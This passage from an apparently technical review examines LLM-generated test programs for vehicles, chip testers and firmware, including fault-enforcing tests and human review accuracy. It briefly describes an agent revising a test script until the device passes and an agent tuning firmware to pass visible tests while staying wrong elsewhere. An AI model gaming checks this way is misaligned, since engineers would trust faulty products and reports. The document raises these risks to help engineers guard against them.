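The models were usually right when they gave an answer, but they missed many matches. This was partly deliberate, because SPAPI-Tester skips a property when the documentation has too little detail for a reliable match, and lists it in the report. For entries with several alternatives, the researchers could change how many matches were missed or wrong by making the instructions stricter or looser. With very strict instructions, up to 100% of the models' matches were correct, but they found fewer than 20% of the correct matches available. With the most relaxed instructions, they found nearly 90% but also made more wrong matches.

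Skipping doubtful properties is better than guessing, provided somebody reads the list of skipped properties. If people look only at the overall verdict, a skipped property has the same effect as a false pass. When any property is skipped, the overall verdict should probably be "incomplete" rather than "passed".

#### Known faults and new ones

The researchers first ran the complete system on 41 APIs that were already known to work. Depending on the model, between 93% and 98% passed all their tests, and the rest were false failures. A common cause was a missing unit for battery power, where the models assumed watts instead of kilowatts.

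To find out whether the tests also catch faults, experts labelled another 109 APIs, of which 38 had faults. SPAPI-Tester detected all 38 and raised four false alarms. This is much stronger evidence that the tests catch faults than the share of tests that run or resemble an engineer's work. But 38 out of 38 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 92%, and the experts could label only the faults they knew about.

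Two engineers wrote tests for the same 12 APIs as the experts and got 10 and 11 of them right. They covered 82% of what the experts tested, compared with 85% for SPAPI-Tester with GPT-4o. The engineers mixed up long, similar names such as `reducedWeeklyRestsForCurrentWeek` and `regularWeeklyRestsForCurrentWeek`, which the models told apart easily. Volvo's experts estimated that most APIs take a person about two hours. SPAPI-Tester took 11 seconds to write the tests and 45 to run them.

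It then tested 193 newly developed APIs and reported 23 failures. Of these, 22 came from bugs in the APIs, which the developers confirmed and began to fix, and one came from a mistake in reading the documentation. The researchers do not report checking the APIs that passed. If the detection rate were 92%, the system would have missed about two bugs.

### What full automation leaves to people

Wang and colleagues write that the pipeline runs without human intervention, but when a test fails, somebody has to decide whether the API, the documentation or the test is wrong. The report helps by showing the matches, values and execution log. If a unit is missing from the documentation, only a person who knows the truck can supply it.

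Volvo could find false passes by deliberately introducing faults. For example, it could swap ECONOMY and STANDARD in a copy of the server and check every night that the tests fail. The 38 faulty APIs would also make a good permanent test set for each new model or prompt.

Volvo's task was unusually well suited to full automation because every test sets a value on one side and reads it on the other, and the virtual vehicle returns exact numbers, unaffected by noise, warm-up or lead resistance. The Stellantis tests are more complex, with loops, waits and sequences of up to 21 instructions for a single step. An engineer can reasonably let software run the Volvo tests unattended but still insist on reading a Stellantis script, such as one that checks whether a car starts without its key.

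The Volvo team has since had models write the server's code as well. *LLM-Powered Workflow Optimization for Multidisciplinary Software Development* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that development time per API fell from about five hours to under seven minutes across 192 API endpoints. Experts checked each stage as the team automated it. The generated code must pass automatic tests, but the system derives those tests from the same documents as the code, so both may share the same mistakes, a risk the Cambridge team also faced with its simulator.

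Reading the table of matches is therefore a better use of an engineer's time than reading individual tests. Each row can affect both the server and its tests, and the truck's engineers know what each signal means without relying on the model. Checking all 420 of the server's properties would take seven hours at one minute each. After that, an engineer would only have to read the rows that change.

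## Programs for semiconductor testers

A chip tester runs the same program on every chip of a type, often millions of them, so one test limit that is too loose can let thousands of faulty chips through. These programs are harder for a model to write than the Volvo and Stellantis scripts because each tester maker has its own programming environment and chip companies keep their programs secret.

Advantest, a Japanese maker of chip testers, has designed a workflow to deal with this. Raut and Zakharchuk (2026) presented it in *CRAFT* (Contextual Retrieval and Assembly Framework for Test Programs) at TestConX, a workshop on chip testing.

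### Below 10% on test programs

Raut and Zakharchuk start from a poor result: several leading models scored below 10% on Advantest's internal benchmark of test programs. Their slide puts this next to two public benchmarks:

| Field | Benchmark | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% |
| Chip design | CVDP | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 36.5% |
| Chip test programs | Advantest's own | Several, not named | Below 10% |

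Every row of the chart has different models and different tasks, so the chart can't show how much harder test programs are than software. Anthropic released Sonnet 3.7 nine months before Opus 4.5, so some of the gap between chip design and software comes from the age of the model. SWE-bench Verified consists of repairs to popular open-source Python projects, which models have probably seen in training. The slides don't specify how many tasks Advantest's benchmark has, how it defines success or whether the models could consult a manual.

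A more useful comparison would be the same models on the same benchmark with and without CRAFT. Raut and Zakharchuk don't report one.

They give three causes for the low score:

- **Secret code.** Test programs sit on companies' internal servers, so models have had no examples to learn from and invent functions that the tester doesn't have.
- **Facts in other files.** A test depends on the pin map, voltage limits, timing and device specification, and a small change in one file can break another.
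- **Varying output.** A model might write the right code 99 times and the wrong code once.

One error in a hundred can't explain a score below 10% on short tasks, but it matters for long programs. If a program has 300 tests and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole program is right about 5% of the time:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

### Adding a temperature pin

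Raut and Zakharchuk give the example of the request "Add TEMP_SENSE pin to the Buck converter test". A buck converter steps a voltage down, and the new pin reports a temperature. An ordinary coding agent edits the file with the measurement code but misses the board description, the test flow and the specification file. It may also invent functions or properties of the pin.

With CRAFT, the work goes as follows:

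1. The agent chooses a prepared workflow and finds every affected file in a knowledge graph, a map of how the parts of the program depend on each other.
2. It retrieves approved examples, the tester's function definitions and the sensor's specification.
3. An engineer reviews and approves its step-by-step plan.
4. The agent writes the code.
5. Deterministic checks test whether the code compiles, whether it follows the coding rules, whether its pins and instruments exist in the hardware definitions, and whether its voltages and currents are within specification. If a check fails, the agent tries again.

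The hardware and specification checks are the most valuable addition, because a compiler accepts either 5 or 50 volts and the wrong voltage can destroy the chip. The talk's abstract in the TestConX (2026) programme describes the fairly modest aim of automating "repetitive editing and propagation tasks" while engineers stay in control. Keeping four files consistent is one such task.

### Errors that pass both the plan and the checks

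The engineer approves the plan before the agent writes the code. This is a sensible point for human review because a misunderstanding is easier to correct before it spreads across four files. But nobody reviews the finished code, so only the automatic checks can stop an error that the agent makes after approval.

Suppose the sensor pin should give 0.75 volts at 25 °C and 10 millivolts more for each extra degree. The sensor must be accurate to within 3 °C, so the limits at 25 °C are 0.72 and 0.78 volts. The engineer approves a plan to "measure TEMP_SENSE and apply the limits from the sensor specification".

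| Error | Visible in the plan? | Caught by a check? |
|---|---|---|
| A function that doesn't exist | No | Yes, by compilation |
| A misspelt pin, `TEMP_SENS` | No | Yes, by the pin check |
| 7.5 volts applied to a 5-volt pin | No | Yes, by the specification check |
| No step to add the test to the test flow | Yes | Probably not |
| Limits of 0.65 and 0.85 volts | No | No |
| A measurement on the wrong pin, which does exist | No | No |
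| A reading taken before the converter settles | No | No |

The loose limits pass because no voltage between 0.65 and 0.85 can harm the pin. They could even come from an approved example, written for an older chip whose sensor only had to be accurate to 10 degrees. A chip whose sensor reads 8 degrees too low gives 0.67 volts and passes the test. If the chip's overheating protection relies on that sensor, it will activate 8 degrees above the intended temperature.

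The easiest remedy is to put the pin, the waiting time, both limits and the datasheet page into the plan. The engineer then approves the actual limits, 0.72 and 0.78, rather than a plan to look them up. Page references are already feasible. *Accelerating Test Development*, from Advantest's American competitor Teradyne, describes a Teradyne assistant that answers engineers' questions with citations to the company's documentation. A related service, in beta, gives coding agents access to the same knowledge.

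Teradyne's *The Best Practice of Program Auto-gen and Audit* describes tools that generate a test program from a customer's test plan and then check the program against the plan. This check should flag a lower limit of 0.65 volts if the plan specifies a different value. It can't detect errors in the plan itself, so the engineer still has to compare the plan with the datasheet.

CRAFT's pin check may also miss a wrong pin assignment. TEMP_SENSE is new, so the agent has to add it to the board description. If the check looks up the pin in that same file, it only confirms that the agent's code matches the agent's own edit. A wiring list from the board's designers would be a better reference.

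CRAFT separates coding failures from hardware and specification failures and handles them differently, but the slides don't say whether the engineer has to approve the plan again if a retry changes it. The engineer should, because the first approval covered only the old plan.

### "Zero Hardware Hallucinations"

Raut and Zakharchuk list "Zero Hardware Hallucinations" as an outcome of CRAFT but report no measurement to support it. They do not give the number of programs generated or the number of errors.

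The claim of "zero" could be true by design in a narrow sense. If software compares every pin and instrument with a correct list, it will block code that invents one, just as the motor rules at the Advanced Photon Source blocked every forbidden command. But this comparison wouldn't catch the wrong pin in the table, which is a real pin, or the loose limits, which are real voltages, so a customer would be wrong to read "zero" as "no errors about the hardware."

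Advantest could test the checks without revealing any customer's code by seeding correct programs with a hundred faults, including loose limits and swapped pins, and publishing how many of each kind the checks caught.

### Memory-test patterns

*Automating Code Generation for Semiconductor Equipment Control from Developer Utterances with LLMs* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) measures how much approved examples help a model write memory-chip test programs in a language that was not in its training data. (Youngkyoung Kim of Sungkyunkwan University, the first author, is not the Kim of the study on correlated errors.) A memory tester contains a pattern generator, which sends commands, addresses and data to the chip with nanosecond timing. Engineers program the generator in a low-level language called ALPG. The "utterances" in the title are developers' requests in ordinary language, and the study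 describes no speech recognition.

One request was for a flash-memory command, 85h, followed by five address cycles and then data. The correct answer has three lines, and the first sends the command:

```
JSR G_LF001_CMDI CE0 TP<#85 TS2
```

The second line handles the five address cycles in a similar way and ends in `TS1` instead of `TS2`.

GPT-4.1 got the sequence of command, address and data right, but wrote it with invented commands such as `CMD_WRITE` and `ADDR_WRITE`. It was very unlikely to produce `G_LF001_CMDI`, because that looks like the name of a company's own subroutine.

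The main experiment used 271 pairs of requests and expert-checked code, and two in-house models with about 70 billion and 65 billion parameters. The table shows how often the output matched the experts' code exactly:

| What the prompt contained | 70-billion model | 65-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| The request only | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| The request and similar examples | 28.3% | 28.9% |
| The request, similar examples and the model's own notes | 31.5% | 33.3% |

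The model wrote its notes on the language from an easy, a medium and a hard example, taken in turn. Kim and colleagues report that adding the notes improved results by 11.1% and 15.2% over examples alone. These relative gains amount to 3.2 and 4.4 percentage points, or at most 9 and 12 more correct answers out of 271. Most of the improvement came from the examples, which is decent evidence for CRAFT's retrieval step.

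The examples have to suit the request, though. When the researchers drew them only from the hardest third of the collection, neither model produced any exact matches. Two methods developed for ordinary programming languages scored only between 0% and 3.2%.

As with the Stellantis scripts, exact match may understate the true success rates. The models also date from 2025, and current ones would probably make better use of the examples. The best method scored about 0.8 out of 1 on a word-by-word measure of similarity, so many wrong drafts must have looked nearly right.

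In the correct answer for the 85h command, `TS1` and `TS2` appear to select sets of timings. If the model wrote `TS2` in the second line and that set were slower, the line would still be valid, but the test would give a slow memory chip more time to respond and pass it. Compiling the code and checking it against a pin list can't reveal this error. An engineer could find it by running the pattern on a chip known to be too slow.

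### Programs that make a chip work hard

Some defects appear only when a chip runs real software. In a system-level test, the manufacturer therefore puts the chip into something like its final product. A phone chip might go onto a board that resembles a phone, where it starts Android, opens apps and streams a video. The manufacturer ships the chip if nothing crashes.

Some of these defects cause errors only under high power or heat, and it is hard to write ordinary C code that produces those conditions. *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Electronic Design Automation (EDA)* (Xu, Schwachhofer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a fine-tuned Code Llama model searches for code that does this on a processor design running on an FPGA.

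The model receives a few earlier programs with their power consumption, sketches a new one in pseudocode and turns it into C. The system runs the program, measures its power consumption and decides whether to keep it as an example for later rounds. A program that doesn't compile or causes an unwanted exception scores zero. The system also adjusts how random the model's output is and favours programs that differ from those it already has, because otherwise the model keeps writing similar programs.

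In 24 hours the loop produced 2,021 programs, about one every 43 seconds. The best one drew 5.042 watts. Genetic programming, an older method that mutates and recombines programs, reached 5.682 watts, 13% more, in 39 hours. Xu and colleagues still consider the model promising because its code is closer to what customers run, while the winning genetic program has no real-world equivalent.

Nobody has to read 2,021 programs to find the one that draws the most power, because they are ranked by measured power, and a poor program wastes 43 seconds before it is discarded. This task is therefore much better suited to unsupervised generation than setting a limit is.

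A program that draws a lot of power may still miss defects, and Xu and colleagues report no trial on defective chips. A program can heat a processor by multiplying numbers without ever checking the products. If a defect makes one product wrong without causing a crash, the chip passes. The engineer should therefore require every stress program to compare its results with known answers, and then try the program on chips that earlier system-level tests rejected.

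### Comparison with a trusted program

Advantest wants to apply the industry's existing checks for new test programs to AI-generated code. In a talk listed by SEMICON Taiwan as *From Assistive to Autonomous*, its product manager Siddhartha Goutham Murali names correlation, guard bands, comparison with a golden reference, and quality gates that a person oversees. In the simplest version of these checks, engineers run the old and new programs on the same chips and compare the readings.

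In translation projects, engineers can check the new program against the old one. Advantest's *Technical Program* (2026) for its VOICE user conference reports that engineers used GitHub Copilot to move a large processor project to a newer version of the company's test software. Teradyne has a package of instructions for agents converting programs from other testers.

Comparing readings is not enough to catch wrong test limits. Suppose the old program has the correct limits of 0.72 and 0.78 volts for the temperature pin, and the translated one has 0.65 and 0.85. If thirty good chips read between 0.74 and 0.76 volts, the readings agree and both programs pass every chip, so the comparison doesn't reveal the wrong limits. Only a chip that reads between the old and new limits, such as one at 0.70 volts, would expose the difference, and a healthy production line makes few of those.

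Teradyne's Virtual Runtime Engine runs a test program without a tester, using recorded or made-up readings. An engineer can feed 0.70 volts to both an older program and the new one and see whether both reject it. A completely new test has no older program to compare with, so the engineer has to get the correct values from the specification and a calibrated meter.

The IEEE International Test Conference's programme, *ITC 2026* (2026), lists an agent framework from Advantest and the chip designer MediaTek for generating test programs, and a Python layer from Intel for "AI-friendly" test programs. Python could help with the shortage of training data, since models are trained on far more Python than code in any tester's own language.

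Published error rates remain scarce. Advantest (2026) reports that VOICE attendees voted one of Zakharchuk's later papers on AI-driven test programs a joint winner of the Best Paper award, but the vote didn't measure accuracy. Teradyne reports, without giving figures, that its instruction packages can shorten development while maintaining quality. One of those packages checks code against naming and coding rules written in ordinary language. If a model applies the rules, its results for the same code may differ from day to day, so a team should keep a deterministic check for any rule that software can express exactly.

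Murali also proposes a standard way to evaluate AI in testing, with benchmarks that run the generated code. Such a benchmark should include faulty chips, real or simulated, because a program with limits of 0.65 and 0.85 volts runs without errors.

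## Tests that copy the fault they should find

Every test a model writes needs an expected value, and the model can take that value from the product being tested. If the product is faulty, the test then expects the faulty result and passes.

### A display that shows 6.00 bar

In this constructed example, a pressure transmitter on a pipe sends its reading to a display as an electric current. It covers 0 to 10 bar with 4 to 20 milliamperes (mA). Zero pressure gives 4 mA instead of 0 so that a broken wire, which carries no current, does not look like an empty pipe. The display's firmware, the software stored in the device, should calculate:

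pressure = (current − 4) / 16 × 10

At 12 mA, this comes to 5.00 bar. But the firmware's author overlooked the 4 mA offset and wrote:

pressure = current / 20 × 10

This display shows 6.00 bar at 12 mA.

An engineer pastes the firmware into a chatbot and asks for a test. The model works out from the code that 12 mA gives 6.00 bar and writes a test that expects that value, so the faulty code passes. The same can happen if the model receives a log of the display's readings instead of the code. A model that receives only the requirement can calculate 5.00 bar and write a test that the code fails.

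Testers use the term "oracle problem" for the difficulty of knowing what result a test should expect. Running the product shows only what it does, so the correct result has to come from another source.

The choice of input matters too. At 20 mA, both formulas give 10.00 bar, so a test at that current passes with or without the fault. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, sort tests into four classes by running them on the faulty and the correct version. Applied to the display, the classes look like this:

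| Test | Faulty firmware | Correct firmware | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 mA, expects 5.00 bar | fails | passes | Fault-revealing |
| 12 mA, expects 6.00 bar | passes | fails | Fault-enforcing |
| 20 mA, expects 10.00 bar | passes | passes | Weak |
| 12 mA, expects 7.50 bar | fails | fails | Invalid |

### Generated tests in three software projects

Charoosaei and colleagues counted how often each class occurs in regression tests, which developers keep and rerun to check that later changes break nothing. They examined 145 pull requests (sets of changes) that developers had merged into SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three widely used Python libraries.

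The researchers put small faults into the changed functions one at a time, for example by altering a constant or a comparison. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but another test could expose. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, received the old code, the faulty new code and the differences between them, but never the correct new code. It had up to six turns to write a test that covered the changed lines and passed.

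| Class | SciPy (3,483 tests) | Qiskit (3,355) | pandas (9,578) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In one SciPy example, the fault was a reversed check for a missing optimiser, so a call with default settings raised an error. The model wrote a test that passed only if the call raised that error.

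Part of the gap between the first two rows comes from the rule that every test must pass. Many test generators treat the code as correct and repair or discard any test that fails. Under this rule, every accepted test either misses the fault or enforces it. The fault-revealing tests in the table still failed after six turns, so an ordinary tool would have discarded them. *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs* (2024) had already warned about this filtering. An agent at a test bench that revises its script until the DUT passes follows the same rule.

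#### When somebody corrects the fault

The researchers then followed the fault-enforcing tests through each project's history. They put the same fault into every version up to 49 pull requests later and ran the test with and without it. At the end, between 83% and 91% of these tests still passed with the fault and failed without it. Nearly all the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the lines that contained the fault. The generated tests revealed only seven of the 2,480 faults the researchers followed, in each case because newer code crashed on the fault.

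If a developer corrects the display's formula, the old test fails as it did in the run without the fault, because its expected value at 12 mA is still 6.00 bar. The developer then has to work out whether the repair or the test is wrong, and someone in a hurry might undo the repair.

The projects' own tests later exposed the fault in 36% of cases in SciPy, but in only 8% in pandas and 6% in Qiskit. Faults can also accumulate, and when the researchers combined up to 24 of them in one version of a project, the generated tests' pass/fail results almost never changed.

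The faults survived so long partly because nobody in the simulation looked for them. They were also artificial, and a stronger model might have questioned more of them. The share of fault-enforcing tests varied so much between pull requests that the true figure for SciPy could be anywhere from 8% to 26%. Still, 92 of the 145 pull requests had at least one fault that led to a fault-enforcing test, so the problem is not confined to a few changes.

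### With and without the code

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much hiding the code helps models write tests that detect faults. They had five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write programs for tasks from three public benchmarks and kept one faulty program per task. When they asked for tests in the same conversation, straight after the faulty program, the tests detected about 14% of the faults. When the model started a new conversation with only the task description, its tests detected about 25%. All five models did better in the new conversation, by 8 to 18 percentage points.

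Giving a model both the description and the code was only 1.9 points better than giving it the code alone, so an engineer who pastes the requirement next to the firmware should not expect much protection against copied faults. Asking the model to reason step by step or to check its own tests did not close the gap either.

Konstantinou and colleagues also looked for other explanations. There were no more tests written from the description than other tests, and they did not consistently run more of the code. They were often less likely than the other tests to use an input for which the faulty program gives a wrong answer. They probably detected more faults because their expected values were better.

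#### A study that seems to disagree

A small study by Ma and Eistv (July 2026), *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, reported that models follow the requirement more than the program. The researchers took ten real bugs from a Java library for handling text and numbers and wrote a requirement in ordinary language for each. Five models then turned each requirement into code that calculates the expected result. For every model except Gemma-3n, the results agreed more often with the researchers' own reading of the requirement than with the program. Results from DeepSeek-V3, the best of them, agreed with that reading 88.9% of the time and with the program 85.9% of the time.

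The three studies differ mainly in what the models received:

| Study | What the model received | Faults | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charoosaei and colleagues | Faulty code | 16,416 artificial faults | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8–17% of tests enforced the fault |
| Konstantinou and colleagues | Task description, with or without faulty code | Models' own mistakes in benchmark tasks | Five, mostly small | 14% of faults detected after writing the code, 25% without it |
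| Ma and Eistv | Requirement only | 10 real bugs | Five older open models | Four of five agreed more with the requirement |

The models in Ma and Eistv's study had no code to copy, so their result fits the other two, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears. The researchers wrote each requirement from the repair, so it described exactly the behaviour that the bug had broken. They compared the models with "the actual implementation" but did not say whether this was the faulty or the repaired version. Their own reading of the requirement agreed with that implementation 95.8% of the time, so even a perfect model could have shown a gap of only about four points.

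#### When showing the code helped

In one study, however, models were more accurate when they saw the faulty code. Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2025), in *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, gave GPT-4o mini and StarCoder the inputs of tests for 36 real Java bugs and asked for the expected results. The models answered correctly 41% of the time with only the test inputs and 54% of the time when they also had the faulty class, the block of code containing the bug.

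But the code also helped the models write tests that compile, and that share rose from 49% to 76%. Among the tests that compiled, the share of correct ones fell:

without the class: 40.7 / 49.4 ≈ 82%

with the class: 53.6 / 76.3 ≈ 70%

The two groups contain different tests, so the comparison is rough. It does suggest a compromise of giving the model function names and input types, but not the code inside the functions. Ma and Eistv did much the same. On a test bench, this would mean supplying the signal names and instrument commands, but not the firmware or its readings.

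Good names can also help a model infer some of what the code is meant to do. An earlier experiment on 24 Java projects, *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024), found that generated expected values mostly matched what the code actually did. The models did up to 15% better when the names in tests were written by developers instead of generated automatically.

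### Expected values from the requirement

These results support deriving a test's expected values from the requirement, without using the product's code or readings. This approach is less reliable when the requirement is vague or when the same model writes both the product and the test.

#### A vague requirement

The display's requirement gives the range but not what the display should show when a wire breaks and the current falls to 0 mA. The correct formula gives −2.50 bar, which is impossible for this transmitter. A model could reasonably write a test with −2.50 bar, 0.00 bar or an error message as the expected result. If it is given the faulty firmware, it will probably choose 0.00 bar, because the firmware shows that value. An operator might then mistake a broken wire for an empty pipe.

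Models often write incompatible programs when given the same ambiguous request more than once, according to *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026), which tested them on 5,216 ambiguous versions of 1,304 programming tasks. A team can check a requirement for ambiguity by asking a model for the expected value several times in separate conversations. If the answers differ, the requirement needs clarifying, but matching answers don't prove that it is clear, because the model may have made the same guess each time.

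Vague descriptions did little harm in the experiments. Konstantinou and colleagues repeated part of their study with weakened descriptions, and the tests still detected faults at a rate 11 to 14 percentage points higher than tests written with the code in view. Ma and Eistv found no link between a requirement's ambiguity and the models' accuracy, but their sample of ten bugs was too small to reveal any but a very strong link.

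The weakened descriptions came from a collection of short, beginner-level problems. A model can often infer what the author of such a problem wanted, but not that a transmitter covers 10 bar rather than 16. If the description omits the transmitter's range, hiding the code does not help, and somebody has to look the range up.

#### One model for product and test

The tests in the study by Konstantinou and colleagues missed three quarters of the faults even when they were generated without the code in view. One likely reason is that a model that misinterprets a task when writing the program can do so again when writing the test. If it scales a 4 to 20 mA signal as 0 to 20 mA, it will also calculate the wrong expected value, 6.00 bar, from the requirement.

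Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, tested the separation of author and tester with newer models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services, such as a room-booking system, along with its own tests. Other model sessions then wrote tests without access to the first conversation. The researchers measured how many of 46 seeded faults each set of tests detected, averaged over five runs:

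| Who wrote the tests | Faults detected |
|---|---|
| The session that wrote the program | 85.1% |
| New Claude session, requirement only | 90.6% |
| New Claude session, requirement and code | 93.7% |
| New Claude session, requirement first and code afterwards | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, requirement first and code afterwards | 85.1% |

Here the code did no harm, but all the programs were correct, so there was no fault to copy. When Claude wrote both the program and the tests, its tests missed faults because it had programmed some details correctly but not tested them. For example, one service had to recognise a repeated payment request even after the user had logged out and back in. The program did so, but none of Claude's tests checked it.

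Switching to another company's model brought no improvement, but the comparison covered only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may simply have been worse at testing. Different models also make some of the same errors, which is another reason not to rely on a second model alone.

Claude sessions that started from the requirement also found gaps in it. The researchers had deliberately left open whether an empty payment identifier was valid. In most runs these sessions asked about it, while the session that wrote the program never did.

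Separate tests can also be wrong, because the tester can misread the requirement. Between 0.7% and 2.3% of the separate tests had a wrong expected value. Since one such test is enough to reject a program, the most thorough set rejected a correct program in 8 of 15 runs. These false failures waste time but do not cause a faulty program to pass.

An earlier count had been 14 of 15, because the researchers' software could not run some of the tests and recorded them as failures. The Claude session that had written one of the programs revealed the problem when it rejected the complaints and identified the cause. A team should therefore let a product's author dispute a failed test and have a person decide who is right.

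Sion and April recommend giving the author only a description of each failure, never the tests themselves. For the display, the description would be "12 mA gives 6.00 bar, and the requirement gives 5.00". An agent that saw the tests could adjust the firmware to pass at 12 mA and leave the reading wrong at every other current.

For a short formula, the easiest protection is for an engineer to work out a few expected values by hand. Calculating three points (4, 12 and 20 mA for 0, 5 and 10 bar) takes a minute and exposes the display's fault, whoever wrote the firmware.

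### Can the test fail at all?

Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests detects faults. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every mutant. A test kills a mutant if it gives a different result on the mutant than on the original. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill, usually leaving out those that behave exactly like the original.

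The table shows three mutants of the display's correct formula and two possible tests:

| Mutant | Test at 4 mA, expects 0.00 bar | Test at 12 mA, expects 5.00 bar |
|---|---|---|
| (current **+** 4) / 16 × 10 | 5.00, killed | 10.00, killed |
| (current − 4) / **20** × 10 | 0.00, survives | 4.00, killed |
| (current − 4) / 16 **/** 10 | 0.00, survives | 0.05, killed |

The test at 4 mA scores one out of three, although it runs the whole formula. Coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, would be 100% for either test.

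In *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2026) had GPT-4o mini and two other models write tests for six Java projects with 393 classes. With a plain prompt, the tests ran 50% of the lines but killed only 34% of the mutants. Before scoring, the researchers removed every test that failed on the original code. This is standard practice, since a test that already fails on the original code cannot distinguish that code from a mutant, but it also discards any test that has found a real fault.

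A test can get a 100% mutation score while enforcing a fault, because the score does not show whether the expected values are right. Suppose the mutants come from the faulty formula, current / 20 × 10, and the test expects that formula's result of 6.00 bar at 12 mA. A mutant with 16 in place of 20 gives 7.50 bar, so the test kills it even though the expected 6.00 bar is also wrong.

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, collected 6,066 hard-to-find faults in programs written by five models and had models generate tests for them. Test sets chosen to reach the highest available mutation score triggered about 32% of the faults but detected only 1% to 2%. In nearly all the cases where a fault was triggered but not detected, the program gave a wrong answer and the test either accepted it or expected something else that did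 not expose the fault.

Hamidi and colleagues then hid the code and had the models write new expected values from the task description. Detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average, and from 1% to 28.6% in the best case, but most faults still went undetected. Mutation testing is good at finding tests that cannot fail, but someone still has to compare the expected values with the requirement.

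### From software to a test bench

All these experiments tested software, mostly small programs, so their percentages do not carry over to a test bench. The closest work on hardware is about checking chip designs in simulation before manufacture. Zheng, Imperial and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* that generated tests can satisfy the available checks without capturing everything the designer intended.

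This copying could easily happen with physical measurements. Suppose ten prototype displays read between 5.98 and 6.02 bar at 12 mA, and a model asked to suggest limits from this data proposes 5.95 to 6.05 bar. Every display with the faulty firmware would then pass, and displays with correct firmware would fail. Readings are useful for estimating how much good units vary, but the centre of the range has to come from the requirement.

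On a test bench, unlike in most software, the engineer can also get the expected value from a physical measurement. The engineer can connect the real transmitter, apply 5.00 bar with a hand pump and read the pressure on a calibrated gauge. This reading doesn't depend on the formula, so a model's misunderstanding of the 4 mA offset cannot affect it. If the engineer feeds in 12 mA from a current source instead, someone must again use the formula to calculate the expected 5.00 bar.

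The rule about expected values protects the limits but not the reading compared with them. The regulator script in the earlier example had the correct limits but still passed a faulty unit because its reading was off by 40 millivolts. Catching that error required a known-bad unit, which tests whether the whole measurement can detect a fault, much as a mutant does for the code.

Full mutation testing is rarely practical on hardware. Charoosaei and colleagues generated 60,780 mutants. Loading and testing that many firmware versions at one minute each would take 42 days. A team could run most mutants on a simulated display and try perhaps ten on the real one.

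Measurement tolerance also lets small faults through. If the test accepts 5.00 bar plus or minus 0.05, firmware that subtracts 4.05 mA instead of 4 gives 4.97 bar and passes. In software, an exact comparison would kill this mutant. On the bench, the engineer has to decide whether an error of 0.03 bar matters, and should base that decision on the accuracy specified in the requirement.

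## How well engineers review generated code

Even with automatic checks, a person has to notice a missing remote-sensing command or an expected value of 6.00 bar that should be 5.00. Researchers have begun to measure how often people notice such errors by giving them model-written code with known faults. None of the experiments described here used measurement code, so their detection rates are only a rough guide to how often engineers would notice faults at a test bench.

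### Judging right and wrong assertions

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a condition is not met, much like a limit in a test script. Participants saw a short function, a description of what it should do and an assertion written by an older OpenAI model, and had to decide whether the assertion was correct.

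| | Correct assertions | Wrong assertions |
|---|---|---|
| Share judged correctly | 74% | 49% |
| Average time when the judgement was right | 103 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Average time when the judgement was wrong | 108 seconds | 97 seconds |
| Average confidence | About 4 out of 5 | About 4 out of 5 |

The programmers did no better than chance at judging wrong assertions. One function returned the numbers that appear in both of two lists, without duplicates. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the correct result is [1], but the wrong assertion specified [1, 1]. Only 10% of participants who saw this assertion noticed the error, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

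On a test bench, the demand for [1, 1] would cause a false fail. So would every other wrong assertion in the experiment, because Kaufman and colleagues counted an assertion as wrong if it rejected at least one correct result. False passes are more dangerous, and they come from assertions that check too little. Participants also rated how completely each assertion covered the function's behaviour, but for the correct assertions these ratings correlated only weakly with the number of bugs the assertion could catch (0.18, where 1 would be perfect).

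Suppose 20 of 100 assertions are wrong and the reviewers have the detection rates in the table. They accept about 59 of the 80 correct assertions and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. The share of wrong assertions among those they accept is:

10 / (59 + 10) ≈ 15%

The review has lowered the share of wrong assertions from 20% to 15% and sent 21 good ones back for unnecessary work.

Most of the assertions came with a model-written comment explaining what they checked. Comments didn't improve accuracy overall. When the comment left out part of what the assertion checked, participants were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% without a comment. That difference could be due to chance, but the incomplete comments clearly raised confidence, from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5. Programming experience made no detectable difference.

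Kaufman and colleagues then asked ten other programmers to think aloud. Of the 12 judgements that relied at least partly on intuition, 7 were wrong. The easier assertions were usually those that people could compare with the description clause by clause, for example by noticing that a requirement for whole numbers was missing. This method helps less with the regulator script, because the requirement does not mention remote sensing and a reviewer would therefore find every clause in place.

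### Supervising a coding agent

The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) could run the code, write their own tests and question the agent that had written it, whereas people in the assertion experiment could only read. Each completed six short Python tasks. In two of them, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied checks did not detect. The researchers had told everyone that these checks covered only basic functions.

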